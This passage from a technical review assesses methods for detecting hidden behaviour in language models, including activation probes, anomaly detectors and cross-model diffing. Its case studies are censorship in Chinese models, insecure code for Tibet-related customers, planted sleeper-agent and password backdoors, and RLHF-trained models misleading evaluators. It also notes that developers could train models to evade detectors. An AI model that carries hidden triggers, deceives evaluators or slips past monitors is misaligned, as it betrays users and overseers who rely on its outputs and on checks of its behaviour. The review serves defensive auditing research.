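A more varied trusted set avoids the need to draw boundaries between domains. There is good evidence that variety helps probes. When Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe on very long prompts as well as short ones, it missed 1.3% of very long attacks, down from 88%, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of very long harmless prompts. Training cost 22 times as much. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes' AUROC with as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would run.

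More data of the same kind is less useful. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes on one to ten spam emails. Using 1,750 harmless emails instead of matching the number of spam emails raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by about 9 percentage points, but lowered recall by 3 points on text messages, which the probes had not trained on.

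Adding variety to the trusted data can make an anomaly detector less sensitive. Suppose a trigger moves the activations 4 units along a direction in which the trusted standard deviation is 1, giving a Mahalanobis distance of 4. If the auditor adds several languages to the trusted data and the standard deviation in that direction rises to 5, the distance drops to 0.8, which is within the range of harmless prompts. Local outlier factor should be less affected, because it compares each prompt only with its neighbours.

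Clean control models help correct for high scores caused by the input rather than by the suspect model. If a long legal document scores highly on the suspect model and on three clean relatives, the document is probably just unusual, and the auditor can subtract the typical clean score before applying the threshold. Unlike widening the trusted set, this subtraction doesn't make the detector more tolerant of whatever is peculiar to the suspect model. The method suits audits better than live monitoring because every prompt has to run through every control model.

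Adding a second check that uses more compute gives the largest measured reduction in flagged traffic, from 5.5% to 0.05% in Anthropic's deployment. It works best if the two stages make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate language model ranked attacks less similarly than two language models did, which is some evidence that a probe and a language model make different mistakes. If the first stage flags 1% of harmless prompts, the second must wrongly confirm no more than one in 10,000 of those to keep the overall false alarm rate to one in a million. The flagged prompts will be the harmless ones that look most suspicious, so the second check's error rate on ordinary traffic can't be used to predict its error rate on them.

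The second checks at Google DeepMind and Anthropic also require knowing the harm in advance, because a language model reads the flagged text and judges whether it concerns cyberattacks or weapons. For an undisclosed behaviour, there is no definition of the harm to give the model. A reviewer may see an ordinary coding question with a plausible answer and be unable to tell whether the alarm was false.

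## Testing detectors on political censorship in Chinese models

Researchers have tested nearly all of these detectors on behaviour that they or their colleagues planted. Political censorship in Chinese language models is a useful exception because the auditor did not plant it. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) warn that planted behaviour may be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the detector's quality. They instead studied Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which answer most questions normally but often refuse, deflect or make false claims when asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

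The auditor also knows roughly which topics to test. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. They asked DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, to comment on each one. For 72 topics, the reasoning used words from the topic but the final answer used none of those words.

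Auditors can also check the models' answers, because Casademunt and colleagues paired 90 questions with more than 1,500 facts. They took these facts from an uncensored model and verified them with another. The Qwen3 models sometimes stated the facts correctly, so missing knowledge does not explain all of their false answers.

In other respects this test is too easy. The censorship is publicly known, and an auditor who knows to ask about Tiananmen has already found the trigger. The triggers are ordinary subjects with a distinctive vocabulary, so a detector can succeed by recognising the subject without detecting the censorship itself. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the behaviour they intended, because some of it could come from censored training text. Some of the censorship also happens outside the model. DeepSeek's online service rejected four of the 646 topics with an error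 message, and no detector could find that filter in the weights. Passing the test does not show that a detector would find a secret phrase, but a detector can hardly be trusted to find an undisclosed trigger if it fails on such well-documented topics.

### Insecure code for customers in Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) reports the result that most resembles a sleeper agent. The security company tested the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. It ran the published weights itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers cannot explain the results.

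The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and added a short description of the customer to the system prompt, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tested 121 configurations, including one with no description. They ran every task five times in each configuration, which gave 30,250 responses per model. A language model then rated the security of the code.

When the prompt didn't describe the customer or system the code was for, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. When the customer was Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, R1 refused 45% of the time, whereas Western models almost always wrote the code. In some of its refusals, R1 had already planned the program in detail in its reasoning.

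Each configuration has 50 × 5 = 250 responses. If they are independent, the standard error of a rate p is

√( p(1 − p) / 250 )

which is about 2.5 percentage points at 19% and 2.8 at 27.2%. The difference of 8.2 points then has a standard error of about 3.8, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 16 points.

That interval is valid only if CrowdStrike chose the Tibet configuration in advance. But the Tibet increase seems to be the largest among 120 comparisons, since the post describes it as "almost 50%" (it is 43%) and the overall range as "up to 50%". If the descriptions had no effect and the true rate was 19% everywhere, the chance that at least one of 120 configurations would reach 27.2% is about 11%. With a true rate of 21%, which is well within the baseline's margin of error, that chance is about 75%.

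The post also gives no rate for an industrial control system outside Tibet, so the code may have been worse because of the equipment and not the place. The researchers do report that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong made code significantly less secure. A consistent pattern across many configurations would be much better evidence than one extreme case. Pooling ten configurations that mention Tibet, for instance, would reduce the standard error to less than one point, but the post does not give pooled rates.

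The automated judge adds some uncertainty. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code in 85 responses that a human had also rated. Random mistakes would make a real difference look smaller, but a judge that was more likely to rate code as vulnerable when it mentioned Tibet could create a difference where none existed.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly more broadly. While being trained to follow the party line, R1 may have learned to associate certain groups with negative qualities, and it may then behave negatively whenever a prompt mentions them.

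CrowdStrike found that a smaller Llama model trained on R1's outputs often had an even stronger bias in its code than R1. Casademunt and colleagues excluded the same model from their tests because it gave significantly fewer false answers on censored topics than R1. If political training caused the insecure code, one would expect both effects to weaken together, so these findings fit that explanation poorly.

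No one seems to have published an independent replication of the coding result. There also seems to be no published test of a defection probe on these prompts, although the prompts are an obvious place to try one.

### Recognising a sensitive topic

A probe run on the Tibet prompts would very probably separate them from the others, but this would prove little. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, fitted probes on nine open-weight models from five developers, using 24 politically sensitive prompts and 24 controls. Every probe classified its own training prompts perfectly at every layer tested. But on Qwen3-8B, probes that separated food from technology or geography from music did so too. Probes fitted to randomly shuffled labels also reached 100% accuracy from the third layer onwards.

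The cause is again the small number of examples. Finding a direction that gives each prompt a chosen score means solving 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which is almost always possible. For example, suppose three prompts have the activations (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The direction (a, b − a, c − b) gives them exactly the scores a, b and c, whatever those scores are. If the labels are 1, −1 and 1, the direction is (1, −2, 2).

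Frank then trained each probe on five of the six sensitive topics and tested it on the sixth. Probes trained on shuffled labels now scored about 50%, as they should, while those trained on the real labels scored between 93.8% and 100%. The table compares these results with each model's answers to 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese. An automated judge rated the slant of the answers, excluding refusals, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda).

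| Model | Developer | Accuracy on held-out topics | Refusals out of 16 | Average slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba | 100% | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba | 100% | 0 | 5.00 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | Zhipu | 100% | 4 | 3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 99.0% | 1 | 4.33 |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 99.0% | 4 | 1.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 97.9% | 4 | 4.83 |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 94.8% | 3 | 1.08 |
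| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DeepSeek | 93.8% | 2 | 3.54 |

Microsoft's Phi-4-mini recognises the sensitive topics as well as Qwen2.5-7B does, but its answers are far less slanted. Recognising a topic is therefore not evidence that a model has a hidden policy about it.

The accuracies are somewhat inflated because Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. Accuracy averaged over a fixed band of middle and later layers was 83.3% for Phi-4-mini and 78.8% for GLM-4. The probes may also have learned to recognise prompts about China rather than political sensitivity, because every control was about a topic unrelated to the Chinese Communist Party. Adding harmless questions about Chinese railways or cooking to the controls would test this.

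### From recognition to behaviour

To find out whether a direction affects the answers, Frank changed the activations while the models were running. For a direction v of length 1, the intervention was

h′ = h − α (h·v) v

Setting α = 1 removes the part of the activation along v, but the experiments on Qwen3-8B used values from 2 to 20. The intervention changes the part along v to (1 − α)(h·v), so α = 2 reverses it, and α = 8 reverses it and makes it seven times as large. These experiments therefore show the effect of pushing the activations hard in the opposite direction, not the effect of removing the information.

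Frank reports that the intervention removed censorship from all four models tested and produced accurate answers in three of them, but the evidence for accurate answers is thin. In a sample of 32 responses from those three models, a human rater judged 15 accurate before the intervention and 17 after it. Evasive answers fell from six to four.

The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but substituted the wrong event in 39% of 96 responses, for example describing Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. The same kind of push along a direction for refusing harmful requests never produced a wrong event, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the errors. The political direction apparently encodes some of the model's knowledge of the events as well as its policy on discussing them.

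The direction that changed behaviour most was also a narrow one, taken from Tiananmen prompts alone. It reduced refusals on that topic from about 100% to zero, while a direction taken from eight topics reduced refusals on a broader set only from 23.6% to about 18%. The Tiananmen result is uncertain because Frank had also used half of the test prompts to set the strength of the intervention. Frank repeated the test with separate prompts, but the model refused none of them even without the intervention, so the repeat could not confirm the effect.

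Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, had earlier fitted a direction to what the model does instead of what the prompt is about. They studied three Qwen models that had been trained on R1's outputs. These models normally reason before they answer, but they left the reasoning section empty on 60% to 75% of 1,455 politically sensitive prompts. They did so on at most about 5% of harmful or harmless prompts. An empty section starts with two line breaks and a normal one with a single line break, so the model's next-token probabilities give each prompt a score:

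score = P(two line breaks) − P(one line break)

To find a direction in the model's activations, the researchers averaged the activations of prompts with high scores, giving more weight to higher ones, and subtracted a similar average for prompts with low scores. On other prompts, the activations' position along this direction closely matched the score. Pushing the 7B model's activations in the opposite direction made it reason again, and it then listed reasons why the Tiananmen protests are a taboo subject in China.

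This is better evidence of a policy, because the direction tracks the model's behaviour and altering it changes what the model does. But the method needs examples of the behaviour, and an auditor who had already noticed the empty reasoning sections would have little need to read the activations.

A detector built around refusals can also miss much of the censorship. Qwen2.5-7B refused one of 16 prompts, Qwen3-8B refused four, and the two Qwen3.5 models released in February 2026 refused none. The average slant rose to its maximum over the same period. Frank describes this as a shift from refusing to steering. With so few prompts, the fall in refusals could partly be chance. Slanted answers were also common from the start. Human reviewers found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's responses in Chinese.

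The slant scores also need some caution, because on a related task the same judge labelled 43 responses as politically evasive and a human agreed on only 14. Small samples also gave a misleading result earlier in the study. With eight prompts, one version of DeepSeek-V3 seemed to censor Chinese topics 75 percentage points more often than matched Western ones, but with 32 prompts the difference was −3 points.

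### Detecting false answers

Casademunt and colleagues came closest to a fair test of a probe when they used probes to judge answers that the models had already written. They fitted the probes on 306 pairs with honest and dishonest instructions, none of which concerned censorship. They tested them on answers that Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave to the 90 questions. The true and false answers were all about censored subjects, so a probe could not tell them apart just by detecting the subject.

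On the 8B model, the probe was about as accurate as asking the model to judge its own answer as though another model had written it, and on the 32B model the probe was less accurate. Asking in this way was nearly as accurate as using GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, to judge the same answers. With the sleeper agents, by contrast, asking the model did no better than chance.

However, the results depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked the 8B model directly whether its last response contained anything inaccurate, it answered yes more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones.

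The researchers also chose the probes using information that an auditor would not have. They tried ten wordings of the training instructions and every layer, and chose among them partly by performance on ten other questions about censored topics. Natarajan and colleagues had found that wording explains most of the variation in such probes, so this choice could matter a lot. The test also favoured the probes, because Casademunt and colleagues kept only those of their 960 initial questions on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate, and left out answers that were hard to classify as true or false.

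Most importantly, this kind of probe can only be applied to an answer the model has given. It can help an auditor who has already asked about Tiananmen, perhaps without knowing the facts, but it will not identify Tiananmen as a topic to ask about.

### Comparing a Chinese model with another model

Two other methods could suggest the topic, because they search for differences between models without a predefined target. One of them, activation-matched finetuning, ranks prompts by how much the suspect model still differs from a matched anchor model. It gave a modest signal on one Chinese model and a weak one on another.

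The first suspect was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the anchor was Qwen's own base model, the version before training to follow instructions. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports two sets of z-scores for the sensitive Chinese topics. The main table gives 5.01 for the cosine score and 4.33 for the distance score, while the appendix gives 3.60 and 4.40. The scores most likely differ because the table covers a separate set of trigger prompts and the appendix covers the group of ten among the 518 prompts that the method ranked, although the main text treats the two sets as the same.

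The appendix figures matter more to an auditor, who would see only the ranking. The group ranked first, at least by distance score. Its distance score exceeds 3.73, the threshold corrected for 518 groups, but its cosine score falls just short.

On DeepSeek-7B, the main table gives z-scores of only 0.85 and 1.76. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 20 of 518 groups will exceed 1.76 by chance. None of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant.

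When the researchers ran the same comparison on the base and instruction-following versions of Llama 2, the sensitive Chinese topics scored below average. This control makes the Qwen result more convincing because it shows that not every model acquires the signal when it learns to follow instructions. The researchers acknowledge that this still doesn't show that Alibaba installed the behaviour on purpose. Their choice of anchor also hides anything the base model had already learned from censored text.

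A more distant anchor avoids this problem but is harder to compare. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, two models whose activations do not correspond entry by entry. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a crosscoder, a network that describes both models' activations with one dictionary of features. They reserved a small part of the dictionary for each model, so a feature in Qwen's part could help reconstruct only Qwen's activations.

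One feature in Qwen's part corresponded to alignment with the Chinese government. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made Qwen produce propaganda, and weakening it made the answer more truthful. The equivalent change had almost no effect on Llama. The feature appeared in every training run, and a similar one appeared in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B.

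This is the strongest evidence that an unsupervised comparison can locate a policy in a released Chinese model, but Jiralerspong and Bricken already expected political features from earlier work and used automated descriptions to pick out potentially concerning ones. Most of the features unique to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. One Qwen feature responded to text about Falun Gong, but changing it had no consistent effect on the answers, so it is another feature that detects a topic without an evident link to a policy.

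Their comparison of a different pair of models is more informative about undisclosed behaviour. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which they had not known about. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama, so an anchor can have political slants too.

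### Designing a fairer test

A fairer test would prevent a detector from succeeding just by recognising the topic. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide a good template in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They gave ten models the same political requests set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese-developed models refused much more often when the request was about China. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the people were peacefully supporting the government. An auditor could run the same requests through a detector, along with uncontroversial requests about China, to see whether its scores track the model's refusals or only the country in the request.

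The test also needs prompts on the same sensitive topic that do and do not change the output. GLM-Z1 offers a natural example. It answered all 32 of Frank's sensitive questions accurately in English but refused some of the same topics in Chinese. A detector that responds to the topic should give both versions similar scores, while one that responds to the policy should score the Chinese version higher. Because the language changes as well, the auditor should subtract the effect that language has on matched harmless questions:

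effect = (sensitive in Chinese − sensitive in English) − (harmless in Chinese − harmless in English)

If the average scores are 9, 4, 5 and 3 in that order, the effect is (9 − 4) − (5 − 3) = 3. The auditor would need to run each prompt many times, since a model may answer truthfully on one run and falsely on the next.

Next, the auditor should repeat the procedure on a model that does not censor these topics. If the effect is just as large there, the detector has not found censorship. Choosing this control by its measured behaviour is safer than choosing it by country of origin. Phi-4-mini, a US model, also refused four of the 16 prompts in Chinese, though Frank attributes this to the prompts' provocative wording.

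A closely related model that censors less would be a better control than an unrelated one. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored significantly fewer of the same 10,030 prompts than R1. Some of that gap may be due to selection, since the researchers chose the prompts because R1 tended to censor them.

The Tibet result needs its own test. The simplest design would independently vary whether the code is for an industrial control system and whether the customer is in Tibet. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% requires about 410 independent responses per configuration for a single planned comparison, or about 1,000 with a correction for 120 comparisons. The smaller Llama model trained on R1's outputs would be practical to test because CrowdStrike found the bias there too, and the original Llama could serve as a control.

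Running a defection probe on these prompts could also help explain the effect. If mentioning Tibet puts the model into a generally harmful mode, as the theory of emergent misalignment suggests, the probe should give higher scores to requests from Tibet than to matched requests from Nepal. If the model merely writes less careful code, the scores might not differ.

However, the probe is unlikely to predict which individual answers will contain flaws. Suppose half the prompts mention Tibet, and 27.2% of those lead to vulnerable code, compared with 19% of the rest. Then 59% of the vulnerable answers and 47% of the secure ones come from Tibet prompts. A detector that perfectly identified the Tibet prompts would have an AUROC of only about 0.56 for vulnerable code, but it would score 1.0 if the researchers labelled the prompts by topic instead of checking the code.

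## Whether success on planted backdoors carries over to unknown behaviour

Political censorship is an unusual test case because the testers did not install it. Most other evidence for these detectors comes from backdoors that the testers planted, and it is only an inference that the detectors would also find behaviour a developer installed without disclosing it. That inference can fail if the undisclosed behaviour differs from planted backdoors in a way that affects detection.

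| Difference | Common planted backdoor | Possible undisclosed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the trigger | A fixed phrase or a stated year | A topic, a type of customer or a combination of conditions |
| Harmful behaviour | A fixed sentence, insecure code or help with harmful requests | A slant, an omission or slightly worse work |
| Installation method | Fine-tuning on explicit examples | Poisoned web text, reinforcement learning or direct editing of the weights |
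| Stage of training | After pre-training, so a clean earlier version exists | During pre-training, so every version may have the behaviour |
| Model size | Often under 15 billion weights | Hundreds of billions of weights |
| Developer's knowledge of the detector | None | Possibly detailed |

Some methods may be unusable if the behaviour entered during pre-training, because they need a second model that may not exist. Activation-matched finetuning needs a clean anchor model, and Khilar's weight comparison needs the exact model the suspect came from. A developer who anticipates a detector can also train a model to evade it, so results on models that weren't trained to evade detection may be too optimistic.

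### Reasons to expect transfer

One argument for transfer is that any trigger that changes a model's output must also change its activations, whoever installed the hidden rule. The model computes next-token probabilities from the residual stream at the final position, using the same weights for every input. If two prompts lead to different probabilities, their vectors at that position must therefore differ by the last layer.

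A detector needs more than a difference between activation vectors, because two harmless questions also produce different vectors. The difference alone doesn't show that a trigger's effect is large, resembles danger, or is unusual.

Results from the sleeper agents provide some evidence that different backdoors can produce similar signals. Probes built from Anthropic's generic yes/no texts worked well on every sleeper agent tested, but one team built all of these models, which had only two harmful behaviours between them. The signal may also be prominent because of how the team inserted the backdoors. Anthropic acknowledges that its experiments show little about deceptive models that arise naturally.

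Some newer evidence concerns behaviour that the testers did not install. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried the probes from *Telling FIBS* on answers to the 90 censored questions that Casademunt and colleagues had collected. On all but the smallest of the six models tested, all four types of probe separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

That is much better than the weak signals that searches without a chosen topic found in released models, but here the researchers had already asked the right questions. They also used only answers that an automated judge rated above 90 or below 10 on a 100-point deception scale, which removed the doubtful cases. If the false and truthful answers came mostly from different questions, the probes could partly have been distinguishing between questions rather than between false and truthful answers.

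Hidden behaviour may not be harder to detect in larger models. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes also improved with model size at detecting agents carrying out a hidden side task. However, in both experiments a prompt told the model to lie or to pursue the side task, so neither shows how size affects the detection of behaviour learned in training.

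Testing a detector on other people's backdoors removes one source of bias, because its builders cannot shape the backdoor to suit it, but they can still choose a convenient one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tests its search method on the *Romeo and Juliet* backdoor, chosen from a released set because its trigger carried the most meaning. The method works best on meaningful triggers.

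### Features shared by several backdoors

In June 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues made a more direct case for transfer, reporting that very different backdoors share a few internal features. They planted seven backdoors in Qwen3-8B. When triggered, four of them made the model comply with harmful requests, print a fixed sentence about watching the user, refuse harmless requests, or give unsafe advice if the prompt named a certain country. Two others made it misjudge the sentiment of a text; one was installed by fine-tuning and the other by editing the weights directly. The seventh locked the model unless the prompt contained a password.

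To find the features, the researchers ran the same triggered prompts through the backdoored model and the clean original. A sparse autoencoder gave each feature i in its dictionary a strength zᵢ in each model. They then calculated

shiftᵢ = average over triggered prompts of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model)

and kept the ten features with the largest shifts in either direction. They did this for three source backdoors, namely harmful compliance, the fixed sentence and the password lock. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of them. Three random sets of ten from a dictionary of about 65,000 would share only about 0.005 features on average, so chance can't explain the overlap.

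All the fine-tuned backdoors used the same training settings. The fixed-sentence and password backdoors also used the same instruction data, and the researchers looked for their features on the same collection of mathematics questions. Any fine-tune made this way might shift the same features, even without a backdoor. Comparing the backdoored models with a harmless fine-tune, as well as with the original model, would test this.

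Mahmoud and colleagues then changed the strength of each feature while the model was running. Suppressing one of them cut the success rate of the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor by 96%, the country backdoor by 79% and the refusal backdoor by 44%. None of these three backdoors had been used to select the features. On the weight-edited backdoor, the largest reduction from any of the five features was 42%.

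Strengthening features on clean prompts could also produce the hidden behaviour. Each of the five features induced the fine-tuned sentiment error on at least 65% of clean prompts, and a generic defection direction induced it on all of them. This evidence is less specific, because many kinds of disturbance may flip an answer that has only two possible labels. Pushing along random directions would show how often arbitrary disturbances do this.

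For detection, the researchers took ten features from the harmful-compliance backdoor and trained a classifier to separate triggered prompts from the same prompts without the trigger. They then applied it to other backdoors without retraining. The table gives AUROCs for their random-forest classifier, which combines the votes of several hundred decision trees. The table omits the harmful-compliance backdoor because the features came from it.

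| Model | Refusal | Password lock | Fixed sentence | Country | Sentiment, fine-tuned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.895 | 0.814 | 0.739 | 0.596 | 0.764 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.705 | 0.504 | 0.688 | 0.492 | 0.649 | 0.608 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.767 | 0.899 | 0.660 | 0.533 | 0.516 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.781 | 0.711 | 0.701 | 0.596 | 0.586 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.801 | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 0.855 | 0.792 |
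| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.504 | 0.464 | 0.211 | 0.730 | 0.570 | 0.496 |

The paper's own averages are higher for five of the six models, ranging from 0.601 to 0.807 across all six. They include the source backdoor and match the results of whichever of two classifiers did better on each model. The average for Qwen3-8B leaves out the weight-edited backdoor, on which the classifier and the best single feature both scored only 0.523.

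The test also may not have been held out. According to the main text, the researchers trained the classifier only on harmful compliance, but an appendix describes training classifiers on features from each backdoored model. If the appendix is right, the scores are not evidence of transfer between backdoors.

Taken at face value, the AUROCs show that some signal carries over, but not enough for an alarm. Their average across the table is about 0.67. If the detector's scores for triggered and clean prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 4% of triggered prompts at a 1% false positive rate.

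Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a backdoor that the shared features did not detect. Its training examples paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and the years 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. The model extended this pattern to unrelated subjects, favouring Mossad when asked for the world's best intelligence agency in a prompt dated 2027. This case is less artificial than most planted backdoors because the model generalised the slant from an association instead of copying examples of slanted answers about intelligence agencies.

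The five shared features did not respond strongly to the 2027 backdoor, and changing them did not reliably control it. The only two features that did were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel. The researchers conclude that the shared features mark a general switch into another mode of behaviour, whereas this backdoor is a narrow bias about one subject. An undisclosed political slant could easily be just as narrow. A detector built on the shared features would then miss it, even if its trigger were a year, as in the sleeper agents.

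### Misleading behaviour that nobody planted

The sleeper agents learned from written examples of bad behaviour. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether the same kind of probe would detect misleading answers that arose without such examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people, or a reward model imitating them, rate highly. If raters overlook mistakes, a model can earn a higher reward by making wrong answers more convincing.

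The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They used two reward models for the question answering, and for the programming they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

After training, the share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for one question-answering model and from 46.7% to 70.2% for the other. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

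Wen and colleagues started from Anthropic's "Are you a helpful AI?" pair, but used a small neural network to classify the activations and searched for the best layer and training settings. The resulting probe worked well on a sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on their own models, even though they reported the best score from the search, which favours the probe.

This result is evidence against the idea that a probe that works on sleeper agents will detect misleading behaviour in general. It is weaker evidence about trigger-dependent behaviour, because these models had no triggers. A sleeper agent has two modes for a probe to separate, whereas a model that argues persuasively for every answer may process its right and wrong answers in much the same way, and some of the wrong answers may be honest mistakes.

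Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, dispute that the behaviour arose under realistic training. They attribute much of it to major bugs that made the models prone to exploiting their reward. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. Whatever caused the behaviour, the probe still failed on Wen and colleagues' models. But if a flaw in training kept a model from working out the right answer, the model could not have represented its own answer as wrong, and there would have been no dishonesty for a probe to detect.

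*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* reports a later, more direct comparison on Llama-3.1-70B, in which some prompts ordered the model to deceive and others only gave it a reason to. A probe trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. A probe trained on instructed lies detected spontaneous ones with an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The 0.918 was for the combination of token positions that worked best.

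Transfer was much worse when the probe also had to classify the type of deception. After training on instructed examples, it correctly classified 99.5% of honest answers, but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception matters more for audits than the reverse, because instructed examples are easy to make, whereas collecting spontaneous ones requires a model that already deceives. The exact figures are uncertain because an automated judge labelled the spontaneous answers, and it agreed with a human only about 85% of the time.

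Spontaneous deception may also differ from the sleeper agents in when a probe can detect it. Anthropic's probes worked well at the last token of the prompt, but a probe for spontaneous deception at that position had an AUROC of only 0.604, even when trained on spontaneous examples. A model with a learned rule can detect from the prompt that the rule applies, whereas spontaneous deception may arise only as the model writes. An undisclosed backdoor would resemble the sleeper agents in this respect if its whole trigger is in the prompt. If the trigger can also depend on the model's own output, a probe on the prompt alone may be too early to detect it.

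According to Cooney and colleagues, lie detectors may also fail to transfer because fine-tuning can produce a reflex, where the model gives a false answer without representing it as false. They surveyed seven existing families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of their answers. If a lie detector fails on a model with this reflex, that does not prove the detector is bad at finding lies. The failure would still be a problem for an auditor, since an unknown developer could also have trained a model to have such a reflex.

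### A trigger planted during pre-training

During pre-training, the developers of Gaperon, a family of French-English models, planted the Latin triggers that switch a model into French or German. Lasnier and colleagues disabled the attention heads that the German trigger shares with ordinary German. This made the model worse at predicting German text both with and without the trigger, which confirmed the overlap. Disabling the shared heads for French had no significant effect in the two larger models, possibly because French was so common in training that the models default to it.

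Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-weight model. They corrupted the trigger so that the model continued in English, then restored the original activation of one component at a time. Let D be the average score the model gives to a set of French tokens minus the average for a set of English ones. The effect of a component is

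recovery = (D after restoring − D corrupted) / (D triggered − D corrupted)

If D is 6 with the trigger, −2 with the trigger corrupted and 3 after restoring one component, the recovery is 5/8, or about 63%.

In the early layers, many attention heads combined the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the final position, with no head contributing more than about 3%. The signal then passed through the middle layers. The perceptron in the last layer, which alone had a recovery of about 62%, was mainly responsible for turning it into French.

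The researchers also fitted a probe at each layer to separate French from English sentences. These probes correctly classified natural French at every layer. On triggered prompts, they classified the activations as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the very end. But corrupting the final position's vector at any single layer almost completely prevented the model from switching to French, so the signal was present throughout.

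Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the direction that represents natural French. The evidence is tentative because the French direction was poorly defined in most of the layers concerned. A simpler explanation is that the probes learned to recognise the language of the text so far, and a triggered prompt is in English apart from the Latin. An English prompt that openly asks for a French answer would be a good control. If the probes indicate English there too, they miss the French answer because they don't measure what the model will write next, not because the trigger conceals it. Under either explanation, a probe for the eventual behaviour can miss a trigger until the last layer.

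Anomaly detectors, which gave inconsistent results on fine-tuned models, look more promising at the middle layers than at the last ones. In the middle layers, the trigger must change the final position's vector somehow, even if the change doesn't look like French. Near the output, the activations it produces may be hard to tell from those of ordinary French. Neither Gaperon study tested this with an anomaly detector.

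Scrambled triggers would be a useful control for such a test. When Kulumba and colleagues put the same nine tokens in random order, the model favoured French on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the real trigger. A detector's scores would be evidence of something specific to the hidden rule only if they were higher for the real trigger than for both the scrambled one and an explicit request for French.

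Both studies concern one harmless behaviour, and Kulumba and colleagues' results for the German trigger were too noisy to interpret. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way. Some plausibly would, because ordinary models can already refuse a request, take a political side or write careless code, and a hidden rule might only need to determine when they do so.

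### Tests that would support the inference

A detector's average recall over many planted backdoors depends on which backdoors the testers included, so a high average would not be enough to show that it catches unknown ones. Suppose a detector catches 95% of backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase and 20% of those triggered by a topic. If nine tenths of the test cases use phrases, its average recall is 87.5%. If developers use phrases and topics equally often, its recall in practice would be 57.5%. Nobody knows what mixture unknown developers use, so testers should report recall separately for each type of trigger, at a threshold fixed beforehand.

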